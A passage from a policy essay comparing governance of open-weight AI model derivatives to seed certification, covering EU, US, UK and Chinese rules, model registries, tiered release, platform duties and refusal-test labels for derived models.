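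One new rule could apply to a derivative however little computation its maker used. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), supplying a system is illegal if its purpose is to produce such material. It is also illegal if the system lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification.

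Under this rule, a company could lawfully supply an image generator with working safeguards, but someone who supplied a version without them might break the law. The ban doesn't depend on lineage or a compute threshold. But because it covers AI systems, it is less clear whether it applies to someone who uploads only the weights. It also has little bearing on a text model such as D.

### The United States, Britain and China

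Özcan and colleagues surveyed other countries in July 2025 and found no binding rules designed for advanced open-weight models in the United States, Britain or China. President Trump had rescinded a 2023 executive order that set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, and the main federal guidance on AI risk was voluntary. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, but it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times A's total.

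China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to both open and closed models. They regulate services, so a company that offered D to the Chinese public would be responsible for D's output, whatever models D was derived from. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

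Britain had no law aimed at advanced open-weight models when Özcan and colleagues wrote, but they expected a forthcoming AI bill to resemble parts of the EU's AI Act. None of these rules requires the maker of a small derivative such as B to check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

### National registries

Some researchers want governments to keep registries of models. *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends that developers report each model's licence and how open it is, including whether users can get the weights and source code. It argues that governments need to know which open models exist because these are harder to control after release and easier to copy and misuse. It also criticises the EU's exemption for open-source models, which it expects to become more dangerous as capabilities grow.

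A registry of this kind would work well for roots, which are relatively few and usually have known developers. Derivatives are much harder to handle. A registry with a high compute threshold would include A but leave out D, while one with no threshold would include hundreds of thousands of hobby projects. If each entry took half an hour, registering the 750,495 derivatives that Wei and colleagues traced would take about 375,000 hours, mostly for models that hardly anyone uses. A threshold based on downloads would be more practical, although a model would enter the registry only after many people had copied it.

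### Tiered release

Another approach is to restrict which models developers release. Özcan and colleagues propose that how open a model is should depend on how much safety its developer has demonstrated. They object to the present system because each company decides for itself. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept the weights private. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, and an updated version of R1 scored higher on general tests.

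Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to define the risk thresholds and test methods. International standards such as ISO certification would be better in principle, but they take too long to agree on. In the meantime, a developer could present a safety case, a structured argument that sets out specific safety claims and the evidence for each.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Models for learning would be freely downloadable and deliberately limited in capability. Models for exploration would serve researchers and businesses, with registration and monitoring that increase with capability. Frontier models would not be downloadable. A regulator would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the fields it affects, and its intended use and demonstrated safety, and the highest rating would decide the tier.

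One criterion is whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning. A model that fails gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. Protections added after pretraining have repeatedly failed such tests, so a strict regulator would restrict nearly every capable open-weight model that relies on them.

Toh and Jain would probably accept that result for frontier models. Under their plan, nobody has to track derivatives, because the regulator assumes that someone will strip the safeguards and asks how much damage the stripped model could do. If the model is weak, that damage may be acceptable, and the state of its distant descendants' safeguards then matters less. This is simpler than certification and protects against malicious makers as well as careless ones. But the health app's developer would still not know whether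 D refuses. A derivative can also become more capable than its root, for example by training on a stronger model's answers.

### Duties on hosting platforms

A platform such as Hugging Face is the closest equivalent to a seed merchant. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model uploaded to a repository is the person who developed and uploaded it, not the company that runs the repository. The platform therefore has no duty under the rules for general-purpose models to check a model's parentage or safety.

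With modest effort, platforms could still show a label only if its hash matches the file, and warn users when a model's parent loses its label. The registry of derivations that Xu and colleagues recommend for licence terms would also show which descendants to retest.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to act on those reports. An unsafe language model is not usually illegal, so this requirement does little for D. A report about an image system covered by the new ban might have more effect.

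Stricter duties on hosts would raise stronger objections. A small host could not afford to test every upload, and one large company would gain much influence over which models people find. Makers of models stripped of safeguards could also move to sites with no checks, taking users with them.

### Objections from open-source developers

A restrictive scheme could reduce the benefits of open weights. Besides private use and adaptation to neglected languages, Toh and Jain list reproducible research, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies. They say Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour open weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, although OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Özcan and colleagues write that some developers expect public scrutiny to find more safety problems than internal tests.

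In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if the risks grew. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones the agency considered, so its finding needs revisiting.

In *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant questioned the need for certification, asking who would use it and for what purpose. Another expected most developers to certify themselves with few bottlenecks and little outside interference, and saw more use for an independent body in disputed cases.

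The discussion concerned whether a model deserves to be called open source, not whether it is safe. Self-certification makes more sense for openness, because anyone can read a licence and see whether the code is available, whereas B's maker cannot tell from B's files whether it still refuses harmful requests. The worry about bottlenecks still applies to safety labels. If platforms or customers came to require them, small makers who could not afford a test could lose their audience, much as compulsory seed certification can exclude farmers who sell traditional varieties.

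### Seed is sold, but weights are copied

Seed law applies mainly at the point of sale. Merchants have premises, stock and customers, and an inspector can open a bag. Producing more seed also takes land and a growing season, whereas anyone with D's file can copy it exactly in minutes and give it away. A maker who never publishes a derivative doesn't have to deal with a platform or an authority at all.

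Software licensing shows what happens when a rule becomes easy to avoid. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) discusses licences that require anyone who distributes a modified program to keep the original terms. These worked partly because rewriting a large program took more effort than complying. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days and released the result under a more permissive licence. One analysis found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The rewrite's legality remains unsettled.

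A model maker can avoid a label's conditions with even less effort by uploading the file under a new name. Comparing weights would often reveal this, but it would not reveal that someone had distilled the model into a new set of weights.

Hatta would rely instead on reproducible builds, in which anyone can recreate an identical file from the declared inputs. If the technical difficulties of repeating a training run can be solved, this could make a maker's account of B's history much easier to verify, but a laboratory would still have to test whether B refuses.

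### People who don't want the label

Seed growers want certification because it helps them sell seed, especially abroad. People who remove a model's safeguards have no such incentive, because "uncensored" models attract users by not refusing requests and would fail certification. Four such models reached Hugging Face's top 30 in autumn 2026 without certification.

An authority would also have to be careful about publishing failures. A list of models with very high harmful compliance rates would warn honest buyers, but it would also help people who want such models to find them. The added danger is probably small when a model's name already makes clear that it lacks safeguards. It is greater when an ordinary-looking model has an unusual weakness. In that case, the authority might publish the overall result but keep the details private until the maker has had time to respond.

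A more basic difference is how many failures each scheme can tolerate. One off-type in a thousand wheat plants costs a farmer almost nothing. If a scheme certified 99.9% of the 750,495 traceable model derivatives, about 750 would remain outside it, and a person who wants help with a weapon would need only one that was capable enough, however safe the others were. Certification is therefore a poor defence against the gravest kinds of misuse. Limiting what the root model can do, for example by filtering its training data, is more relevant there.

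### Who would still use the label

Certification would be most useful for catching accidental losses. Nobody in the invented family wanted to weaken A's refusals. A maker who checked only text quality could have published the worst of Kadadekar's compressed copies in good faith. A required refusal test would have found the problem before anyone downloaded the file.

The health app's developers could also make a better choice of model. At present they may see two medical models with similar accuracy and model cards, and have no way to know that one answers 2% of harmful requests and the other 40%. The maker of the safer model cannot easily prove the difference either, so makers have little reason to spend money on safety. A trustworthy label would let careful makers compete on safety.

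Buyers, insurers and platforms could make the scheme work without a law that covers every upload. A hospital could accept only apps built on labelled models, an insurer could charge more to cover apps built on unlabelled ones, and a platform could rank labelled models higher in its search results. These measures would affect commercial users, who have customers and reputations to lose, but not private experimenters.

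Buyers might read too much into the label. D could pass with a rate of 3% and still comply with harmful requests from a determined user, or give bad medical advice that a refusal test doesn't cover. The health app would need its own tests for those problems, including some on the finished app with its real opening instructions and filters.
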